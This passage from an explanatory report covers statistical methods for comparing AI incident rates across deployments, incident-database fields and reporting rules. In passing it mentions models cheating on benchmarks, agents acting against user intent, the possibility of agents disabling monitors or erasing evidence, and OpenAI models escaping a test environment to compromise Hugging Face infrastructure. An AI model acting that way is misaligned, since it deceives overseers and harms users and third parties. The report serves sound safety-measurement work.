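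Gray Swan weights the 25 scenarios equally when it averages them, but some situations come up far more often than others in real work, so these scores don't measure how often a model cheats in real use. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%. If only one real task in 10,000 resembled that scenario, and the model behaved the same way in use, it would cheat in 0.01% of tasks. For a customer whose work consisted entirely of such tasks, the rate would be 100%.

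The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, expresses the view that the results carry over to higher-stakes settings. This view has some support. Faisal cites Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat during training later showed more serious misalignment. That is a reason to worry about a model with a high score, but it doesn't show how to convert the score into a rate of serious incidents.

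The ranking also depends on the hazard. Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting instructions hidden in the material an agent reads, even though OpenAI's and Anthropic's models took the first seven places for cheating. Gray Swan funds its own public tests but sells private evaluations to AI developers, a possible conflict of interest. It publishes its results by model and environment, so outsiders can check some of its work.

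Gray Swan's public competitions are harder to interpret. Participants try to break models without knowing which company made them, which prevents them from trying harder against a particular company. In the latest round, 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts succeeded, but only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants broke any model, so skill clearly varied. If the best attackers concentrated on certain models, those models would have higher break rates even if they were no easier to break.

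Even when models are tested under equal conditions, those conditions can differ from those of public use. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that its results do not reflect performance in public deployment, because AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled.

### Before and after a change

An operator that changes a model or adds a safeguard can compare its own incidents before and after the change. This avoids many of the differences that complicate comparisons between companies, but the users, the tasks and the method of recording must stay the same.

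The timing of a change can also make a comparison misleading. If a deployment averages ten incidents a month, chance alone will produce a month with 17 or more about once every three years. An operator that adds a safeguard after such a month can expect about ten incidents the next month, a fall of at least 41%, even if the safeguard does nothing. Road-safety researchers face the same problem, known as regression to the mean, when engineers rebuild a junction after an unusually bad year. Comparing against a longer period before the change reduces the error.

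Comparing a deployment with a similar one that did not change can help remove the effect of other trends. Suppose incidents fall from 40 to 24 per million tasks where the operator added a safeguard, and from 50 to 40 where it did not. The rates fell to 0.6 and 0.8 times their earlier values, and 0.6 divided by 0.8 is 0.75, so the safeguard's estimated effect is a 25% reduction, not 40%. This assumes that both deployments would otherwise have followed the same trend.

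### When each case is its own control

The case-crossover design, which Maclure developed in 1991, suits risk factors that come and go, such as a phone call or a setting that a user switches on for an hour. It compares the period just before an incident with an earlier period for the same person. *Medication use and the risk of motor vehicle collision* explains that this controls for fixed traits such as age and sex, whether or not anyone measured them.

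The best-known example in road safety is *Association Between Cellular-Telephone Calls and Motor Vehicle Collisions* (Redelmeier and Tibshirani, 1997), a study of 699 drivers who had mobile phones and had been in crashes with substantial property damage but no injuries. Phone bills showed when each driver had made calls on the day of the crash and during the week before. About 24% had used their phone in the ten minutes before the crash, according to the summary *Cellular phones and automobile accidents*. The study estimated that the risk of a collision was about four times as high during a call.

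In the simplest version, with one earlier period per driver, the calculation uses only drivers whose phone use differed between the two periods:

**odds ratio = drivers who phoned only before the crash / drivers who phoned only in the earlier period**

If 20 drivers phoned only right before the crash and 5 phoned only in the earlier period, the odds ratio is 4. Drivers who phoned in both periods or in neither do not affect it.

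The earlier period is a fair comparison only if the person was driving then. If people made most of their calls from the car, including periods when they were at home would make phoning while driving look more dangerous than it is. The time of the crash must also be accurate, or a call for help afterwards could be counted as a call beforehand.

Comparing different people measures their overall risk rather than their risk during a call. *Risk of Accidents or Chronic Disorders From Improper Use of Mobile Phones*, a review of many studies, found that people who use mobile phones have about 1.4 to 1.6 times the accident risk of people who do not. This is compatible with a fourfold risk during calls, because most people spend only a little of their driving time on the phone. A driver who phones for 5% of that time, at four times the usual risk, has only 1.15 times the total risk of a driver who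 never phones. Longer calls, or other differences between the two groups, could explain why the review's figures are higher.

An operator of coding agents could use the same design to study a setting that lets an agent act without asking for approval. The operator would check its logs for whether each affected user had the setting on in the hour before an incident and in the same hour a day earlier. If 30 users had it on only before the incident and 10 had it on only the day earlier, the odds ratio would be 3. The user, the project and usually the model are the same in both periods.

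The design cannot compare two models if each user only ever uses one of them. It also does not control for causes that change along with the setting. For example, people may switch off approvals when they are in a hurry, and the hurry itself may cause the incident.

A general trend can also distort the comparison. If everyone uses a setting more each week, the setting will be more common just before an incident than earlier, even if it is harmless. The case-time-control design corrects for this by making the same comparison among people who had no incident. If the odds ratio is 3 among people who had an incident and 1.5 among those who did not, the corrected odds ratio is 3 / 1.5, or 2. *A comparison of pharmacoepidemiological study designs* (Ravera, van Rein and colleagues, 2012) applied this design and the case-crossover design to psychiatric medicines, using records of 3,786 people who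 had been in traffic accidents and 18,089 who had not.

### One system at several sites

Comparing sites that use the same system says more about how each site uses it than about the system. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, separate the parts of the risk in a formula:

**expected loss = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E(S | H)**

P(F) is the probability that the system fails, P(H | F, A) is the probability that a failure leads to harm at automation level A, and E(S | H) is the average severity of that harm. The formula assumes that automation does not affect how often the system fails. Srivastava and Sah point out that this may be wrong if, for example, companies test highly automated deployments more thoroughly.

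Two hospitals could use the same medical system, which fails once per 1,000 cases at both. If staff at the first catch 90% of the failures before they do harm and staff at the second catch 20%, the second hospital will have eight times as many harmful incidents (0.8 per 1,000 cases, compared with 0.1). But a log that includes near misses could make the first hospital look worse, because its staff notice more failures. A fair comparison of oversight therefore needs the same kinds of patients and the same rules for recording near misses at both hospitals.

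### Rates that companies report themselves

Companies choose their own units, definitions and methods of detection, so their published rates are rarely comparable, as Waymo's and Tesla's different benchmarks show. Even rates from a single set of tasks can be far apart. Kouremetis cites three estimates of cheating on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark:

| Audit | Estimated cheating |
|---|---|
| NIST, the US standards agency | 0.3% of logs |
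| Meerkat study | 3.4% of successful runs |
| Kouremetis, with no instruction against cheating | 37.1% of successful runs |

Converting the figures to the same denominator removes only part of the difference. The models in Kouremetis's test passed 41.5% of their runs on average, so successful runs with cheating made up about 15% of all runs, still about 50 times NIST's figure. The audits may also differ in which models they covered, whether the models had internet access, and how thoroughly someone read the logs. If three companies had each published one of these figures about its own models, a reader might have ranked the companies by a difference that came mostly from the audits.

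### Counting incidents by company

Unequal disclosure can dominate a count of incidents by company, as a list from METR shows. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* contains 44 cases in which an agent took steps that clearly went against its user's intention:

| Source | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes with new models | 21 |
| METR's own evaluations | 18 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
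| Companies that shared incidents anonymously | 2 |

Anthropic's publications contributed seven times as many incidents as OpenAI's. METR included every public incident it found that was described in enough detail, so a company that publishes more detailed accounts gets more entries. The difference in counts may therefore reflect how much each company publishes rather than how often incidents occur. The same caution applies to comparisons between Anthropic's models, since 13 of its 21 incidents involve Mythos Preview and only one involves Opus 4.6.

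Proportions within the list are unreliable too. METR picked its own 18 incidents as the most interesting from a larger set that included more than 100 solutions involving cheating. It reports that no agent on the list effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence, but an agent that had done so would have been less likely to get caught and listed. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

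*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* counts the incidents in a public database by deployer. In May 2024, Tesla had 39 entries, Facebook 36, Google 28, Amazon 21 and Cruise 12. Tesla had more than three times as many entries as Cruise, but it had also sold millions of cars, while Cruise's whole fleet was about 950 cars when it recalled their software in 2023. The ranking also reflects who contributes to the database, because four named people had submitted about half of its 657 incidents.

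A larger collection of incidents does not solve the problem. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents to the financial filings of companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft accounted for 76% of these incidents. The researchers wanted to know whether companies had warned investors about such risks, and they did not present the counts as a safety ranking.

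The matched sample leaves out OpenAI, which was not registered, even though OpenAI is linked to more incidents in the full collection than any registered company except Alphabet. Deliberate misuse makes up 43% of all 9,001 incidents but only 8% of the matched ones, partly because the records list no responsible company for 1,706 of the 3,828 misuse incidents. A company whose tools mostly help anonymous scammers could therefore have a low count.

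In their results by company, the researchers assigned each incident to the deployer, or to the provider if they could not identify a deployer. A company that sells its models to others therefore gets fewer incidents than one that runs its own products. Companies had reported fewer than 2% of the matched incidents, so the counts mostly reflect what journalists and other outsiders found.

A raw count also omits severity. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 unverified user reports of misbehaving agents. A language model rated 41% of them as causing no real damage and 3% as severe.

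### How much bias would explain the gap?

Researchers can also check a comparison between deployments by asking how large a bias would have to be to explain the result, as with the British police software. Srivastava and Sah suggest two established methods for incident databases: bounds, associated with the economist Charles Manski, and sensitivity analysis, associated with the statistician Paul Rosenbaum.

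Bounds give the full range of answers that fit the data under a stated assumption. Take two deployments that each perform 10,000 tasks, with 60 recorded incidents for A and 20 for B. If every record is genuine and a task can have at most one incident, the possible relative risks are:

| Assumption about recording | A's true risk relative to B's |
|---|---|
| None | 0.006 to 500 |
| Each deployment records at least a quarter of its incidents | 0.75 to 12 |
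| Neither deployment's recording probability is more than twice the other's | 1.5 to 6 |
| Both record the same share | 3 |

The data alone establish almost nothing about which deployment is riskier. An analyst can conclude that A is riskier only by defending one of the last two assumptions, perhaps by auditing a sample of tasks from each deployment. The ranges would be wider if they included uncertainty from chance.

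Unequal disclosure could explain the entire gap in METR's list if Anthropic were seven times as likely as OpenAI to publish a detailed account of an incident. That is plausible because one company's incidents come from three system cards and the other's from one blog post.

A similar calculation works for confounding, which occurs when another factor, such as task difficulty, differs between the groups and affects the risk. Let g be the number of times as risky a hard task is as an easy one, and let p_A and p_B be the shares of hard tasks. The difference in task mix multiplies the apparent relative risk by:

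**bias = [1 + p_A(g − 1)] / [1 + p_B(g − 1)]**

In the example of easy and hard tasks, g is 10 for system A, p_A is 0.9 and p_B is 0.1, so the bias is about 4.8. Dividing the apparent relative risk of 3.03 by 4.8 gives 0.63, the same result as standardising to B's mix.

The bias cannot exceed g, even if A does only hard tasks and B only easy ones. So a factor that at most doubles the risk cannot by itself explain a threefold gap. But biases multiply, so a twofold difference in reporting and a 1.5-fold effect of task mix would together be enough to explain it.

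### Conditions and typical errors

| Comparison | Condition it needs | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Chance decides who gets which system, and incidents are equally easy to detect in both | Trusting a system that hides its mistakes |
| Same tasks for each system | Identical instructions, tools and scoring | Reading a test score as a rate in real use |
| Before and after a change | Stable users, tasks and recording | Crediting a safeguard with a return to normal after a bad month |
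| Case-crossover | A factor that comes and goes, and a fair earlier period | Mistaking a general trend for an effect |
| One system at several sites | Similar tasks and the same recording rules | Blaming the system for a site's weak oversight |
| Companies' own rates | The same unit, definition and method of detection | Ranking companies by differences between their audits |
| Raw counts by company | Equal use and equal disclosure | Penalising the company that publishes most |

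## What an incident database should record

Many comparisons between AI deployments fail because nobody recorded which version was running, how someone noticed the incident, or how much people used the system. A database can collect the first two with each incident. The amount of use needs a separate file, because people also use the system when nothing goes wrong.

Existing databases collect little of this. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* compared the AI Incident Database with the AIAAIC Repository in 2024 and found only six fields in common: an identifier, a headline, a description, a date, the developer and the deployer. Neither database listed a software version.

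### The fields

| Field | What to enter | Analysis it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Definition and severity | Which version of the rules the event met, and the harm on a fixed scale | Comparing periods with different reporting thresholds |
| Dates | When the event began and ended, when someone noticed it, and when they reported it | Correcting recent totals for late reports |
| System and version | Product, model and version, including parts from other companies | Before-and-after comparisons, culpability analysis |
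| Permissions and safeguards | What the system could do without approval, and which protections were on | Case-crossover studies of a setting |
| Detection | Who or what noticed the incident | Estimating how many incidents went unnoticed |
| Contributing factors | Factors for every party, each marked present, absent or not checked | Comparing how common a factor is in incidents and in ordinary use |
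| Fault label | Who assigned it, when, and on what evidence | Culpability analysis with and without disputed labels |
| Near misses | The same fields, with the outcome marked "no harm" | Estimating how often a failure leads to harm |

Some incidents have no clear boundaries. Paeth and colleagues describe disinformation campaigns that run for years and contain many separate harms, so editors may log a whole campaign as one incident and log a single fake video as one incident too. A record should therefore give the number of events and the number of victims separately. If it also gives the severity, an analyst can handle a change in the threshold for inclusion by counting only the incidents that qualify under both the old and new rules.

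Separate dates matter because reports arrive late. Abraham and colleagues found a mean delay of 170 days for self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database, which makes recent months look safer than they were. Epidemiologists correct for this with a method called nowcasting. In its simplest form:

**expected final count = incidents recorded so far / share normally recorded by this point**

If a database usually has 40% of a month's eventual entries after 30 days, last month's 20 entries will probably grow to about 50. The estimate will be too high if reporting has become faster, as it has for deepfakes.

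For AI agents, Ezell and colleagues recommend that reports include the exact model and system version, the tools the agent had, and what each tool allowed it to do. They also want developers to record whether the agent gained access to each tool with the user's credentials, with the developer's, or through an account it created itself.

If a database records how each incident was detected, researchers can use a version of capture-recapture to estimate the total number of incidents, including those that were missed. Suppose an automatic monitor finds 60 incidents, users report 40, and 20 appear on both lists. The database has 80 distinct incidents, and the formula that researchers used for Danish crashes gives an estimated total of (61 × 41) / 21 − 1, or about 118. The true total is probably higher, because monitors and users both tend to detect the most obvious failures.

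The field for each contributing factor should include a "not checked" option, because an empty field could mean either that the investigator found nothing or that they didn't look. One classification scheme that Paeth and colleagues describe handles a similar problem by separating known technical causes from likely ones.

Near misses are usually more common than harmful incidents, so they can reveal a change sooner. The AI Incident Database already accepts them, and one early entry concerns Uber's self-driving cars running red lights. But people report near misses less consistently, so analysts should count them separately from harmful incidents. To allow culpability analysis, a company's internal log should also include incidents that the AI system did not cause.

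### One incident, recorded twice

Here is a poor record of an invented incident:

> 15 March 2027. AI agent cancels hundreds of hospital appointments. Cause: user error.

A better record of the same incident would look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Definition and severity | One event, 212 patients. Nine waited over two weeks longer for treatment. No known injuries. Level 2 of 5 under version 1.3 of the rules |
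| Dates | Happened on 25 February, 09:10 to 09:50. Noticed on 26 February. Reported on 5 March. First news story on 15 March |
| System and version | Scheduling agent 4.2, installed on 20 February, running on another company's model (version listed) |
| Permissions and safeguards | The agent used a clerk's login and could cancel without approval. The hospital had switched off the warning for bulk changes on 22 February |
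| Detection | A patient phoned. The hospital's automatic monitor raised no alert |
| Contributing factors | Clerk: asked the agent to clear "the Thursday clinic" without giving a date. Agent: cancelled every future Thursday. Hospital: set no limit on bulk cancellations. Agent's developer: built no confirmation step. Model's developer: not checked |
| Fault label | "User error", assigned by the agent's developer on 1 March from the clerk's request alone. The hospital disputes it |
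| Near misses | On 11 February, version 4.1 cancelled 14 appointments after a similar request. A clerk restored them before any patient noticed |

The poor record uses the date of the news story, which puts the incident in the wrong month, and presents one company's opinion as the cause. The better record identifies several things the hospital could fix. It also shows that version 4.1 misread a similar request, so returning to that version might not help. With enough records like this one, researchers could study whether switching off the warning raises the risk.

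### The exposure file

The operator should also report its total use for each period, broken down by version and type of task, and the share of tasks that each detection method covered. California already collects similar data from companies that test self-driving cars.

Suppose the scheduling agent's developer files these figures for all its customers, covering the last full quarter of version 4.1 and the first full quarter of version 4.2:

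| Version | Task type | Tasks | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | Single bookings | 3,800,000 | 0 |
| 4.1 | Bulk changes | 40,000 | 200 |
| 4.2 | Single bookings | 4,100,000 | 0 |
| 4.2 | Bulk changes | 160,000 | 400 |

Incidents doubled, and the rate per thousand tasks rose by 80%, from 0.052 to 0.094. But every incident involved a bulk change, and the rate per thousand bulk changes fell from 5 to 2.5. If detection was equally good for both versions, the new one is safer at bulk changes, and customers are using it for them four times as often. If only the total number of tasks had been recorded, the new version would have looked less safe.

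Operators have to report how much they use a system even when they have no incidents. If 100 hospitals each run 1,000 tasks a month and ten of them have one incident each, the true rate is 10 in 100,000. If only those ten hospitals report their use, the rate appears to be 10 in 10,000, which is ten times too high. Usage figures are also needed to judge whether a month without self-driving incidents is reassuring, since the cars may have driven millions of miles or been parked.

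An exposure file would help less with deliberate misuse. A developer can count the requests its filters block, but nobody can count scams made with models that criminals run on their own computers.

### Objections to reporting use

Companies may object that usage figures reveal their market share. A regulator could collect the figures in confidence and publish rates instead, but if it also published the number of incidents, anyone could work out usage by dividing that number by the rate. Publishing the change in each company's rate since the previous year, rather than the rate itself, would reveal at most how fast its usage was growing. Another option is to round the usage figures to within 10%. This would add little uncertainty to a rate based on 25 incidents, which chance alone already makes uncertain by about 40% either way.

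Privacy is a more serious concern for the incident records than for the exposure file, which needs only counts. An agent's logs can contain private messages and passwords. Ezell and colleagues suggest including redacted logs in the report and keeping the full logs for investigators. Those logs must be kept long enough for investigators to use them. In 2025 they noted that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, much shorter than the mean reporting delay for self-driving incidents. They recommend keeping logs longer where incidents are more likely or could be more severe.

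The cost of classifying millions of tasks is an easier problem, because a random sample is enough. About 4% of the tasks on version 4.2 are bulk changes. A sample of 1,000 tasks would typically give an estimate between 2.8% and 5.2%, and a sample of 10,000 would give one between 3.6% and 4.4%. Regulators could also exempt systems with few users.

Companies can game any reporting threshold. If they have to report losses above $10,000, for example, some will value a larger loss at $9,500. Inspectors can look for a cluster of incidents just below the threshold, but only if companies log those too. The European Commission's draft reporting form, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), requires a company that files a first report and then decides the incident was not reportable to explain why. Inspectors could check a sample of those explanations.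 Companies could also inflate their usage figures by counting trivial tasks, so the regulator should define the task types and have someone outside the company relabel a sample of tasks.

The hardest objection to answer is that reporting rules can penalise companies for being honest, since a company that searches carefully finds more incidents and looks worse. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* notes that the two databases it studied offer no incentive to report, and that fears about data privacy may deter people from reporting. The Commission's form states that filing it is not a conclusion that the system failed or caused the incident. That helps, but it does not by itself stop a court from using the facts in the report. Confidential reporting offers more protection but makes the results harder for outsiders to check. A reasonable compromise is to keep individual reports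 confidential, publish totals along with how the incidents were detected, and penalise companies for concealing incidents rather than for having them.

### What the rules require in December 2026

None of the main reporting rules requires the data needed to calculate a rate:

| Rule | Who reports | What triggers a report | Public? | Exposure data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | No duty to publish | No |
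| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones | A serious incident involving the model | No duty to publish | No |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Catastrophic harm, and certain security breaches, losses of control and deception by a model | Reports are confidential; anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 | No |
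| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Large frontier developers | Similar to California | No duty to publish reports | No |
| OECD common reporting framework | Nobody has to; governments and databases can adopt it | An event that meets the OECD's definition of an incident | Depends on who adopts it | Not required |

The European Union has postponed most of its rules for high-risk AI. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the rules will apply to uses such as hiring and credit scoring from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

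The reporting duty in Article 73 has formally applied to providers since August 2026. The amended timetable, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, postpones only three sections of the Act, and Article 73 is not in any of them. But the rules that define which systems are high-risk are postponed, so the duty probably has little practical effect until December 2027.

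Even then, the Act will cover most older systems only if their design changes significantly. Reports will therefore tend to rise as customers replace old systems with new ones, whether or not the new ones cause more harm.

The draft form for Article 73 already includes several of the recommended fields: separate dates for the incident, its detection and the report, the software version, and possible root causes. It has no specific fields for permissions, safeguards or the method of detection. It has a field for the number of users affected, but that number measures the size of the incident and cannot serve as the denominator of an incident rate.

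The duty to report serious incidents involving general-purpose models is already in force. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms that the July amendments did not postpone it, although companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. The Commission published a separate form for these incidents in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

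In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI informed the EU's AI Office. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they have had and where the EU was affected. Their answers will give the Commission a count, but to estimate a rate it would also have to ask how many comparable tests or tasks the models had run.

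EU reports will also be scattered because, as Mengesha and colleagues point out, reports under the two duties go to different authorities, which have no mandate to combine them. According to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, financial firms already report major computer incidents through a third channel, under another law, and need to file an additional AI Act report only when fundamental rights are involved, as with discriminatory loan decisions. The draft form includes a question about whether the company has already reported the incident elsewhere, which should help analysts find duplicates.

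The EU could collect exposure data without a new law. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release, and the Commission has to publish guidance and a voluntary template for their monitoring plans by 2 September 2027. The Commission could use the template to request figures on how much each system is used, broken down by version and type of task.

California's SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law did not cover the Hugging Face incident. The likely reason is that the law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury.

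California's requirements may become stricter. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered new safety rules in September after alarm over such incidents, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), and the state announced its next steps on mandatory standards in November. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report.

The OECD's framework is a voluntary, common list of questions for incident reports. It makes records from different countries easier to combine. The European Commission says it wants its own reporting to align with the framework (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). If the OECD added an optional exposure file, countries that adopted the framework could start with compatible figures.

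### Why the other databases are still needed

A mandatory register can contain only the harms that the people who wrote its rules thought of. Journalists reported the Hugging Face incident even though it fell outside California's law, and a news-based database can include it without any change to that law. Such databases also cover harms that few reporting rules would capture, including the disinformation campaigns that Paeth and colleagues found hard to divide into events. Their editors should look for new and unusual cases, even though this makes the totals useless as a measure of risk.

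Confidential databases are better for learning about mistakes that people would not admit in public. Since 1976, pilots and other staff in US aviation have reported their own errors and near misses to a system that NASA runs for the regulator. NASA removes identifying details before it publishes the reports, and warns users that the number of reports does not measure how often a problem occurs. An AI version could collect the logs and candid explanations that companies leave out of public statements.

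News-based and confidential databases can also help check the mandatory register. If a newspaper describes an incident that meets the legal threshold but is missing from the register, the regulator has a reason to question the company. To make such checks easier, all the databases should use the same identifier for the same event. A cybersecurity programme that partly inspired the AI Incident Database's founders does this for software flaws, giving each one a single number that companies, researchers and governments can all cite.
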